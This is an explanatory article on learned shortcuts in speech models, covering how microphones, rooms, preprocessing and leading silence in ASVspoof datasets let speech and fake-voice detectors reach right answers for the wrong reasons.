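# Learned shortcuts in speech models: how recording artefacts and preprocessing come to trigger a system's responses

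## What is a learned shortcut in a speech model?

A speech model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in recorded sound and produces a label, a transcript or an answer. Its rules come from training, in which developers supply many recordings with the right outputs and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its own outputs come close to them. A learned shortcut is a cue that has no part in the task but predicts the right output in the training recordings, so the model comes to rely on it. If a hospital records its patients on one device and healthy volunteers on another, a network can learn to tell the two groups apart by device hiss without learning anything about the illness. It will do well in that hospital's own tests but may fail at another clinic.

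### From sound wave to output

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a recorder measures the voltage at fixed intervals. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform, and the number of measurements per second is the sample rate. At 16,000 per second (16,000 Hz), a common rate for speech, thirty seconds of sound become 480,000 numbers. Each number combines the voice with background sounds such as a fan, echoes off the walls, and the recorder's electrical noise.

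Many models start from a spectrogram, a grid that holds the energy of the sound at each frequency and each moment. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, does this. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe its preprocessing in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. It converts all audio to 16,000 Hz, cuts it into 30-second segments, and computes the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. Each segment becomes a grid of 80 by roughly 3,000 cells. A steady mains hum makes a horizontal stripe in this grid, and a stretch of digital zeros makes an empty block. Both patterns are much more obvious than the difference between a tired voice and a rested one.

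Other models learn their own description of the sound. The network in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes the raw waveform and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of audio, about every 20 milliseconds. It first trains on unlabelled audio, so no label marks which part of the sound is voice and which part is room. The procedure hides about half of the time steps, and the network trains to pick the true content of each hidden step from 101 candidates. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers add an output layer and train on labelled examples of one task. Researchers call networks of this family self-supervised speech models.

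A speech model's output depends on its type. A classifier gives a score for each category, say 0.93 for "synthetic voice", and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A speech recogniser gives text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, distinguish three generations of recognisers. The oldest, such as wav2vec 2.0, map sound to characters with no language model. Whisper has a decoder that generates text and has learned which words tend to follow which from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest systems pass audio embeddings to a large language model already trained on text alone. From Whisper onwards, a transcript therefore depends partly on how likely the words are as text. During Whisper's development, for example, Radford and colleagues found that it often output plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because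 many of its training transcripts included speakers' names.

An audio-language model answers questions about a recording. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an audio encoder produces embeddings, a projector converts them into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the reply. Versions for spoken dialogue add a component that generates speech. A stray cue in the audio can therefore affect systems differently. In a classifier it shifts a score, while in a recogniser it can add words that nobody spoke to the transcript.

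### Clever Hans and the 2020 account

Machine-learning researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a model reaches right answers through a cue nobody meant it to use. The name comes from a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to changes in the questioner's posture and face at the right number of taps. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

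Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many such cases together as shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. They classify the rules a network might learn by the data on which each one works. Some rules do not fit even the training examples. Others fit those but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of examples and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works.

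Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily labelled new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use location. Their medical example is closer to what happens with speech. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the pneumonia rate there.

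Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the system is meant to do, not on whether the cue is part of the speech itself. Nothing in the star pictures makes shape the right answer and location the wrong one, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The same applies to sound. A program for detecting replayed speech is supposed to react to the distortion that a loudspeaker adds, but that reaction would be a fault in a program for detecting depression.

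### Artefact, confound, trigger, domain shift

Suppose a clinic records its patients in a tiled room and a university records healthy volunteers in a studio. The echo in the patients' files is an artefact, a trace left in the audio by recording, processing or assembling the dataset. The place of recording is a confound, a factor that correlates with the label because of how the data was collected. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, call this rather common in medical datasets. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, adds differences in microphones and preprocessing as possible confounds. Preprocessing is everything done to a file before it reaches the model, such as resampling, trimming or noise removal.

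The echo is not yet a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to tidy up the field's vocabulary, puts the line in a useful place: a spurious correlation is a fact about the data, and a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. (The survey also asks writers to keep "confounder" for its narrower meaning in causal statistics, which draws such relations as graphs and uses the word for a common cause. Much of the literature uses it for the shortcut itself.)

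The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by sampling. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is linked to the birds only by how the pictures were collected. Most recording artefacts are of this second kind. Age is harder to classify. If older people get a disease more often, a voice model that estimates age has found a real correlation, which Ferrer and colleagues would not necessarily call spurious. But they insist on comparing such a model with one that gets only age, gender and accent, because otherwise nobody can tell what the audio contributed.

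A spurious trigger is an artefact or non-speech sound whose presence sets off or changes a model's output. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) studies one example, Whisper's tendency to produce text for files in which nobody speaks. The term describes the model's behaviour in use, whatever the cause. The triggers discussed here are accidental, unlike those in computer security, where a "trigger" is a pattern that an attacker has deliberately planted in the training data.

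Domain shift is a difference between training and later conditions that can lower accuracy even in a model that learned the right cues. Ginjala and colleagues tested a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned transcription from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. It got 1.79% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's own test recordings and 32.15% wrong on Fair-Speech, where people in the United States read prompts into mobile phones. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between the two kinds of recording. This gap alone doesn't show whether the model learned a shortcut, because a network can learn sensible cues to consonants and still lose them on a poor phone line. Radford and colleagues suspect that models with excellent benchmark scores may be exploiting quirks of the benchmark, but accuracy on other recordings would drop whether a model relied on such quirks or lost sensible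 cues. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to change one property of the audio and see whether the output changes.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips, half positive (from people with a voice disorder, for example) and half negative. Microphone A recorded 450 of the 500 positives and 50 of the 500 negatives, and microphone B recorded the rest. The rule "A means positive, B means negative" is right for 450 positives and 450 negatives, or 90% of the clips. Suppose also that a real cue in the voice gives the right answer for 80% of the clips.

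Training lowers the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the average over all clips of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that has only the microphone cue gets its lowest loss by always giving 0.9 to the likelier label. That loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. With only the voice cue, the lowest loss is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. Guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for each label, gives a loss of about 0.69. The microphone cue therefore gives the lowest loss of the three, and the formula has no term for whether a cue has anything to do with the voice.

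If the two cues' errors are independent, combining them optimally lowers the loss further, to about 0.25. If the voice cue in a clip from microphone A points to "negative", the microphone gives odds of 9 to 1 for positive and the voice gives 4 to 1 against, which leaves 9 to 4 for positive. The reverse case works the same way. The microphone therefore determines every decision, and the real cue only changes the model's confidence.

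Here the shortcut is the better predictor, but a network can also rely on a worse predictor if it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two cues and controlled separately how well each one predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input. The core cue was right 90% of the time. When they amplified the other cue enough, networks relied on it more than on the core cue, even though it predicted the label less well. With the less predictive cue right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold, this bias grew as the networks got deeper. Linear models showed almost none of it, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

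Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic vectors and images, so the step to audio is an inference, though I would think a safe one.

Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic vectors and images, so applying their findings to audio is an inference, though a small one. A constant hum is present in all 3,000 columns of a Whisper spectrogram, and a fixed silence at the start of each file is always in the same place. Hoarseness, by contrast, shows in some vowels, and differently in each speaker. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Larger models and datasets do not reliably help. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark that pairs sounds with misleading backgrounds, found that large pretrained audio models also relied on background, at least when they had only a few examples to learn from.

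### Why a test from the same collection misses it

Developers usually shuffle their collection and set part of it aside for the final test, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 clips. Because shuffling roughly preserves the proportions, about 90% of the positives in the test set also come from microphone A, and the microphone rule again scores about 90%. If someone then gathers new clips for which each microphone records half of the positives and half of the negatives, the rule is right half the time.

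| Rule the model uses | Test clips from the same collection | Clips where microphone and label are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| "A means positive" | 90% | 50% |
| Real cue in the voice | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who chooses a model by the first column will choose the wrong one. A bigger test set of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no less misleading. The collection contains 100 clips that break the pattern (50 positives from B and 50 negatives from A), and the microphone rule gets all of them wrong. However, the developers can find these clips only if they noted which microphone made each file.

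Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, measured the effect on real recordings of everyday sounds. They trained one classifier on data in which every clip of the class "liquid" also contained a woman speaking. Its recall, averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips so that guessing gives 0.5, was 0.847 when the liquid test clips also contained this speech and 0.579 when they did not. A classifier trained on liquid clips without speech scored 0.829 in both cases. The first classifier had therefore learned to use speech as a shortcut for detecting liquid. With only 50 test clips per class, the margins of error are around 0.06, much smaller than the drop. Classifiers for birds (with wind), cars (with male speech) and applause (with laughter) also lost accuracy when the accompanying sound was missing. However,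 a correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut. The classifier for dogs, whose training clips all contained a clock, scored 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without it.

### How researchers score these systems

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, means little without a baseline. Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a system that is 90% accurate on data where 95% of the samples belong to one class, which is worse than the 95% it would get by always choosing that class.

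The F1 score combines precision, the share of clips labelled positive that are positive, with recall, the share of real positives that the model finds. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The microphone rule has a precision and a recall of 0.9 on its home collection, so its F1 is also 0.9. But a program that calls every clip positive gets 0.67 on the same balanced data, so a model can get a middling F1 without telling positive clips from negative ones. Ferrer and colleagues advise against the measure and prefer an expected cost, which weights each kind of error by the harm it does.

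Research on detecting fake voices mostly measures performance by the equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each clip for how likely it is to be bona fide, that is, real human speech. Raising the threshold for accepting a clip rejects more real speech but lets through fewer spoofed clips, meaning synthetic, converted or replayed speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to score spoofed clips higher than real ones, which can happen when a shortcut reverses between training and test. The EER makes a system look somewhat better than it would in actual use, because the threshold is set on the test data.

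The standard measure of transcript errors is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a person says "please turn the lamp off" and the system writes "please turn lamp of thank you", there is one deletion, one substitution and two insertions against five words, so the WER is 80%. Insertions can push it past 100%. Text that corresponds to no speech in the audio is called a hallucination. If a file contains no speech at all, the WER is undefined because the correct transcript has zero words, so researchers have to count hallucinated text in some other way.

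A voice activity detector (VAD) is a program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. Simple ones compare the loudness of each short frame with a threshold, and newer ones are neural networks. Whisper has a version of this built in, because its training included segments without speech, for which the correct output was a special "no speech" marker. Researchers studying shortcuts mostly use a VAD to extract the non-speech segments and train a classifier on those alone. If the classifier predicts the label better than chance, and the VAD worked, some property of the recording other than speech must correlate with the label. VADs make mistakes at the edges of words and on breaths, so a segment marked as silence can still contain a little of the voice.

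## What does a recording carry besides the words?

Even a pause in a recording contains the room, the microphone and the effects of every program that processed the file, and all of these lie under the words too. Engineers describe the acoustic part with one equation:

y = h ∗ x + n

Here x is the speech as it leaves the mouth, h is the combined response of the room and the device, n is noise, and y is the waveform in the file. The star stands for convolution, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the current and earlier input numbers, with the weights listed in h. If h is (1, 0.5), the input 4, 2, 0 comes out as 4, 4, 1, because half of each input number is added to the next output. A real response has hundreds or thousands of weights, which describe echoes, resonances and the microphone's uneven sensitivity to different frequencies.

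### A fixed filter becomes a constant

Convolving two waveforms multiplies their spectra at each frequency, and taking the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. In a log spectrogram, a fixed response therefore adds the same amount to a given frequency band in every frame. For example, a microphone might weaken a high band by 12 decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit in which a difference of 10 dB means a tenfold difference in energy. The table shows the effect on that band in three frames of speech.

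| High band, in dB | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 30 | 50 | 40 | 40 | −10, +10, 0 |
| Through the microphone | 18 | 38 | 28 | 28 | −10, +10, 0 |
| The same, plus noise at 28 dB | 28.4 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 32.6 | −4.2, +5.8, −1.6 |

The averages of the first two rows differ by exactly the microphone's 12 dB. The original speech isn't available for comparison, but over half a minute of talk the vowels and consonants largely average out, so a file's average spectrum reveals a good deal about the device. Subtracting that average completely removes the microphone's effect in the second row. It also removes whatever is constant in the speaker's voice, which matters if the task is to recognise the speaker or chronic hoarseness.

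Noise survives because its energy adds to the speech before the logarithm. In the third row it raises the quietest frame by more than 10 dB and the loudest by only 0.4 dB, so no single constant can undo both changes. Distortion survives for a similar reason, since a microphone that flattens loud peaks leaves soft sounds unchanged. It also adds components at 1,500 and 2,500 Hz to a pure 500 Hz tone, which a filter cannot do. A long echo also partly survives, because half a second of reverberation spreads each sound over about fifty frames. In *Characterisation and simulation of telephone channels using the TIMIT and NTIMIT databases*, Kamper and Niesler imitated telephone lines with a filter and added noise. The noise contributed most to the improvement in recognition accuracy over a plain band-pass filter.

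### Telephone handsets and speaker recognition

Speaker-recognition researchers found the limits of mean subtraction in the 1990s. Handsets then had either a carbon-button microphone, in which sound pressure changes the resistance of packed carbon granules, or an electret, in which it moves a charged membrane. For *HTIMIT and LLHDB*, Reynolds recorded 53 people in a sound booth, each speaking into nine handsets and one high-quality microphone. The recognition system learned each voice from about 24 seconds of speech on one device, with the mean subtracted and silent frames removed. It misidentified men in 6% of tests on the same device and 30% on a different one, and women in 17% and 45%. When the system was trained on men's speech from one poor-sounding carbon handset, its error rate was 13% on speech from the same handset and 74% on speech from another carbon handset.

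Phone calls differ in both line and handset, but Heck and Weintraub (1997), in *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, found that handset type mattered most. In their 30-second tests with male callers, the equal error rate (EER) was 6.0% when the caller used the same telephone number as in training, and 5.4% when the number changed but the handset type did not. It rose to 25.9% when the handset type changed. The calls weren't labelled by handset, so Heck and Weintraub used an automatic detector to label them. On test recordings, the detector missed 1.1% of carbon handsets and mislabelled 0.2% of the others as carbon, although it had been trained on the same ten handsets. They also found that every caller's most similar voice model among the other speakers came from the same type of handset, which suggests that the system's similarity scores partly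 reflected the telephone rather than the voice.

Speaker verification can still depend on which mobile phone made the recording. *A Multi Purpose and Large Scale Speech Corpus in Persian and English* (2019) tested impostors who used the same phone model that the true speaker had registered with. The equal error rate was 1.48% for men and 1.79% for women when the true speaker kept that phone, and rose to 4.61% and 15.54% when the true speaker switched to another brand.

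Current systems still have this weakness. In the *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026), programs extracted one person's voice from a recorded conversation. Speaker similarity was the measure most sensitive to a change of microphone between the conversation and the reference recording.

### Naming the phone from the speech

Audio forensics uses the same traces as evidence of which device made a recording. In *Speaker-Independent Microphone Identification in Noisy Conditions*, Giganti, Cuccovillo and colleagues (2022) estimated the speech in each recording from a dictionary of typical speech spectra, subtracted it, and averaged the remainder over time. A classifier using that average identified the right phone out of 21 in 99.2% of cases, on speakers it had not trained on, compared with about 5% for guessing. White noise 20 dB weaker than the recording cut the accuracy to 36.0%. Training and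 testing on denoised recordings brought it back to 83.6%, so the noise had mostly covered the device signature rather than destroying it.

In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played speech from 30 people through a loudspeaker in an echo-free room and recorded it on 20 recent smartphones. They evened out the volume and tested a neural network on people whose voices were not in its training data. The network identified the phone almost perfectly when the audio was sampled at 44,100 Hz, and with at most 92% accuracy at 16,000 Hz, which keeps only frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. The phones recorded in two batches of ten, so a difference between the sessions could have helped the network tell the batches apart, but not the phones within each batch.

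The same dataset gives a rough idea of how much of a phone's signature comes from the filter h. Salvi and colleagues measured each phone's response with a rising tone, applied that response to clean audio, and trained the network on these imitations. When tested on real recordings, its accuracy was about 9% lower on average than when it had been trained on real recordings. The imitations lack some effects of the phone's software. Two Xiaomi models recorded nothing above 8,000 Hz even in files with a 44,100 Hz sample rate, and the Moto G9 Power seemed to replace every stretch without speech with zeros.

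### Traces of preprocessing

Preprocessing scripts leave similar marks, which are often more regular. These marks can become shortcuts when a dataset combines two collections, one for each label, that went through different scripts.

Resampling is the simplest case. A file can hold frequencies only up to half its sample rate. The catalogue entry for LDC's *WTIMIT 1.0*, a speech corpus, describes telephone speech as having 8,000 samples per second and a range of about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Converting such a file to 16,000 Hz adds samples but no new frequencies, so the band from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz stays empty. If patients were recorded by phone and healthy volunteers in a studio, a model can predict the label from the share of energy above 4,000 Hz, even though all the files now have the same sample rate.

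Lossy compression, as in MP3, saves space by discarding sound that listeners would barely notice. Encoders commonly drop everything above a cut-off frequency, which is lower at lower bit rates, and blank out weak bands for a few milliseconds at a time, leaving holes in the spectrogram. Saving the result as an uncompressed file does not restore the lost sound. The cut-off and the holes can then distinguish a class of recordings downloaded as podcasts from one recorded directly in a laboratory. Resampling to 16,000 Hz removes everything above 8,000 Hz, which hides a cut-off at 15,000 Hz, for example, but leaves the holes at lower frequencies.

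A microphone in a quiet room still produces small, fluctuating values, known as room tone. Long runs of exact zeros usually come from software, and they are easy to count. Voice generators, editing programs and phones that mute pauses can all produce them. These runs may therefore occur in only one class of a dataset, where a model can learn to use them as a shortcut, as happened with silences in fake-voice benchmarks.

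Trimming removes quiet stretches from the start and end of a file, which measurably changes the time before the first word and after the last. If one laboratory's script leaves 50 milliseconds of silence and another laboratory does not trim at all, the length of the silence is enough to tell their recordings apart. A strict threshold also cuts off breaths and soft consonants, which makes the speech start more abruptly.

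Networks often need clips of equal length, and each way of padding short ones leaves its own pattern. In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) padded with zeros, which reveal the clip's original length. Salvi and colleagues repeated short tracks, which makes the sound periodic. In *SEAM*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026), whose model distinguishes scripted from spontaneous speech, padded with background sound, which can change the background partway through a clip. They avoided joining recordings because their spontaneous sources were often shorter than their scripted ones, so joins would have been more common in the spontaneous class. Length can also correlate with the label in medical data, for instance if patients read one sentence and volunteers read a page.

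Volume normalisation makes files equally loud, but it amplifies noise along with speech. If two recordings both have noise at −70 dB, but one person speaks at −20 dB and the other at −40 dB, raising the second file by 20 dB matches the voices but lifts its noise to −50 dB. If the patients in a dataset have weaker voices than the other speakers, their files will therefore have louder hiss. Normalising to a fixed peak also leaves a trace, because every processed file then has the same largest value.

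Noise reduction lowers the background noise in pauses, weakens some high frequencies, and can leave short, isolated tones where it removed noise unevenly. A hospital might apply it to recordings from a loud ward but not to the volunteers' recordings, which don't need it. Noise reduction does not reliably remove the traces of the recording device. When Giganti and colleagues ran clean recordings through their denoiser, which they had chosen partly because it preserves microphone traces, the accuracy of microphone identification fell only from 99.2% to 95.1%.

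Kovalev and Manocha tested whether a model would exploit some of these differences. Their scripted class came from audiobooks and read Wikipedia articles, and much of their spontaneous class came from podcasts and other, often noisier sources. They normally mixed background noise into the training clips and avoided joins. Without these two defences, the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a scripted clip scores higher than a spontaneous one, rose from 0.929 to 0.956 on their own test data. On 720 clips from job interviews, where both classes included clean and poor recordings, it fell from 0.899 to 0.732. Leaving out only the added noise lowered it to 0.752, so the model's main shortcut was probably to treat clean audio as scripted speech. All versions had the same volume normalisation and filtering, so the experiment did not test the effect of those steps.

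### What embeddings retain

Many classifiers now work from the embeddings of a pretrained network instead of the waveform. To find out what an embedding contains, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the embedding alone. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, Wang, Qian and Yu (2025) found information about the recording device in three kinds of speaker-recognition embedding from the 2010s. With each kind, a probe picked the correct handset out of six far more often than the 16.7% expected from guessing.

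Newer networks also retain such information. *S-JEPA* (2026) reports that a linear probe could identify the audiobook chapter a clip came from with 88.2% accuracy using embeddings from HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model, and 93.2% using those from the paper's own model. Because one person often reads several chapters of a book, the paper attributes this to subtle variation in delivery and recording, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the recording. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) controlled the room by simulating it in *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations*. Probes on a general audio model's single-channel embeddings recovered reverberation time, room volume and room shape better than chance in rooms absent from the training data, though the kind of sound was easier to recover. *All I Hear is Noise* inferred the recording site from real clinical data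 in a stuttering corpus, with an F1 of up to 0.89.

A successful probe shows only that the information is there. As *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) points out, the probe may use a correlate that the original model does not use.

Ewert and colleagues tested whether a change of microphone alters the decisions of voice-disorder classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. All the training speech came from one type of headset microphone. They applied the responses of the 20 POLIPHONE phones to recordings of 323 other speakers. Averaged over the phones, the mean recall for healthy and disordered voices fell from about 84% by 2.7 points with wav2vec 2.0 and 2.5 points with HuBERT. The worst phone, the Moto G9, lowered it by up to 12.5 points. Changing the microphone also reversed 10% of the wav2vec 2.0 decisions and 7% of the HuBERT decisions, more than the average loss suggests, because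 some reversals corrected errors. This is domain shift rather than a shortcut, because all the training speakers used the same type of microphone and it therefore could not indicate who had a disorder.

Ewert and colleagues suspect that the Moto G9 is difficult because it strongly weakens frequencies between 500 and 2,000 Hz, whereas Salvi and colleagues describe its response as almost flat. The phone mutes whatever it does not classify as speech, so its response may be hard to measure with a test tone. The simulation leaves out this muting, which no fixed filter can reproduce, so the real phone might affect the classifier differently.

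Sounds too faint to matter to a listener can shift a recording's embedding. Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, first measured how far an embedding moves when an actor says the same sentence twice in the same way. They then added steady sounds to the pauses of a single take. In five self-supervised networks, an added sound 24 to 34 dB below the recording's own background, less than a two-hundredth of its energy, moved the embedding as far as the second take had. For Whisper's encoders, the sound had to be louder, at 4 to 18 dB below the background. Leaving out the pauses after the network has processed the file does not fully remove the shift, because these networks mix information across time. Averaging only speech frames whose own input contained no added sound still left about 28% of it.

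The shift in the embedding did little harm to most tasks. Dense sounds 20 dB quieter than the speech raised the word error rate by 0.5 points when they fell in pauses and by 5.6 points when they fell on speech, although the sounds in pauses generally moved the embedding more. Kovalev and Manocha offer a geometric explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so when the embedding changes from e to e′, the score changes by w · (e′ − e), where w is the list of weights. If noise moves a two-number embedding by (0, 0.2), the weights (3, 0) leave the score unchanged, but the weights (3, 5) raise it by 1.

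Kovalev and Manocha trained their classifiers on clean recordings, where the added noise could not predict anything, so giving it weight would not have lowered the training loss. In a dataset where one class has slightly noisier pauses, a weight on that second number would lower the loss. They did not test this, but the formula implies that a classifier trained on one dataset may respond to faint noise even if a network trained on another does not.

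## Why did fake-voice detectors come to rely on silence?

Most researchers built fake-voice detectors using recordings in which real speech had long silences before the first word and after the last, and synthetic speech mostly did not. The recordings come from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that started in 2015. The organisers publish labelled examples of real and spoofed speech, teams train detectors on them, and the organisers rank the detectors on a separate evaluation set. Researchers keep using the datasets long after each competition, so a flaw in one can affect years of published results.

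### Zeros, clicks and beeps in the 2017 data

The 2017 competition was about replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of another person to a system that checks identity by voice. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, describe how the problems with its data were discovered. In 2018, two of them found that some genuine files began with exact zeros and that a common type of statistical detector was using them. They could fool it by adding 60 milliseconds of zeros to a spoofed file. Another team had reported an equal error rate (EER) of 0% on this version of the data, which Chettri and colleagues give as an example of performance too good to be true.

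The organisers then released version 2.0, which corrected the known faults and, according to the survey *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022), described the devices and rooms more fully. But the correction was incomplete. Chettri and colleagues found that many decisions of a neural detector trained on version 2.0 depended heavily on the start of the file. They then inspected every training and development recording by eye and ear, and found large differences between the classes.

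| At the start of the file | Bona fide training files | Spoofed training files |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 36.4% | 2.5% |
| Telephone keypad tone | 0% | 45.6% |
| More than 10 ms of exact zeros | 19.1% | 0% |

The keypad tones came from the way the replays were made. The people preparing the data had joined many utterances into one long track with a tone between them, played the track through a loudspeaker, and recorded it again. They then cut the new recording at the tones, which sometimes left part of a tone in an utterance's clip.

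The detectors barely needed one possible shortcut, a tone that occurs in almost half of the spoofed files and in none of the real ones. Chettri and colleagues took spoofed development files that contained a tone and that their detectors had correctly rejected, and cut off the first 250 milliseconds. Of the five detectors, the most affected changed its decision on 3 of 136 files, and two changed none. The loudspeaker and the second recording had probably left enough other evidence to reject the files. This experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone added a tone to real speech.

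The clicks mattered much more. One of the five detectors was a neural network modelled on the winner of the competition. When the researchers cut the first 100 milliseconds from real evaluation files that began with a click, this network rejected 118 of the 513 it had accepted. Pasting a click onto spoofed files that it had correctly rejected raised the share of all spoofed files it accepted from 11% to 52%. The network needed four seconds of audio and repeated shorter clips to reach that length, so a single click could occur several times in its input.

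Removing everything before the first word and after the last had the largest effect on how the same network classified real speech. It rejected 51% of the real evaluation files, up from 11%. Retraining the network on trimmed speech raised its equal error rate (EER) from 10.7% to 14.6% but made it less sensitive to clicks. With a click added to every trimmed test file, the retrained network had an EER of 18.0%, compared with 36.2% for the original.

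### Silence before the first word in 2019

The 2019 competition included a task for synthetic and converted speech, which became the field's standard benchmark. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes its source, the VCTK corpus, in which 107 people read English in a chamber that absorbs most echoes. The organisers divided the speakers between training, development and evaluation, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a voice. They also used six spoofing programs for the training and development sets and 13 for the evaluation set, 11 of them new. Neither precaution addressed the silence at the ends of the files.

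Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, explain why real recordings contain more silence than fake ones. Text-to-speech programs usually start with the first word and stop after the last, because developers trim the pauses from the training recordings. Pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. The people who read for VCTK paused before and after each sentence, and those pauses were left in the files. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median of 0.77 seconds of leading silence in the bona fide evaluation files and 0.05 seconds in the spoofed ones.

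To test how well a detector could do with this difference alone, Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the length of each file's leading silence. Its EER was 15.1% on the evaluation set, far better than guessing. It was higher on the development set, at 31.1%, because fewer of the six programs there leave noticeably short silences.

This result shows that the cue was in the data. To test whether ordinary detectors used it, the researchers trained three larger networks of different designs on spectrogram-like input. They left the files whole, trimmed the silence at both ends, cut out a random 2.4-second section, or did both. Only the whole files gave the networks consistent access to the leading silence, and the evaluation EERs with these files were 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3%. In every other condition the EERs were at least 19%, worse than the small network achieved from one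 number.

One network trained on trimmed speech had an equal error rate of 0.7% on the development set and 26.3% on the evaluation set. Without the silence, it could therefore identify speech from the six programs it had trained on very well, but not speech from new ones. Testing on unseen attacks usually helps to expose a shortcut, but here the old and new text-to-speech programs both produced short silences, so a detector that relied on them appeared to generalise.

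Müller and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a type of network that processes sound in sequence, on untouched files and then trimmed only the test files. Its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.3%. They also trained RawNet2, a raw-waveform detector that the organisers had chosen as an official baseline for 2021, with and without silence. Its EER was 3.6% with silence and 15.5% without. Elabid and Arar point out that it is unclear from the description whether the RawNet2 test files were trimmed too. Finally, giving the three larger networks the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve their results, presumably because they could already infer it from the audio.

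### The hidden subsets of 2021

Teams in the 2021 competition had to train on the 2019 data, so the difference in silence remained in the training set. By then the organisers knew that detectors might depend on it, and they added a check that they kept secret from the 54 teams. For each task, they used a voice activity detector (VAD) to cut all non-speech segments, including pauses between words, from a portion of the test files (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*). The teams scored these files along with the rest, but their results on these files did not count towards the ranking.

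The ten best systems in each task did clearly worse on files with the non-speech removed. In the two tasks with artificial speech, performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording and so keeps its pauses. The length of the silence would explain this pattern. But performance also fell in the replay task, and playing a recording through a loudspeaker does not change how long its pauses are. In that task, the detectors must have lost useful evidence in the sound of the pauses, or the cutting itself must have made them less accurate.

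The 2021 results also show how the shortcut can harm genuine speakers. One task combined recordings from the 2019 benchmark and two voice-conversion competitions. The best system had an EER of 0.55% when all the bona fide speech came from the 2019 benchmark, and 23.4% when it came from the 2018 voice-conversion competition. Scores for spoofed files differed little between sources, so the main problem was the low scores detectors gave to real speech from unfamiliar collections.

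Liu and colleagues suspected that silence contributed to the loss of accuracy. To test this, they scored each file by its share of non-speech. This score separated the real speech in the 2019 benchmark, which comes from VCTK, from the real speech in the 2018 competition with an equal error rate of 11.9%. A detector that had learned to expect the usual amount of silence in VCTK would therefore treat much of the other real speech as fake. But the collections also differ in speakers and equipment, so this comparison cannot show how much of the loss was due to silence.

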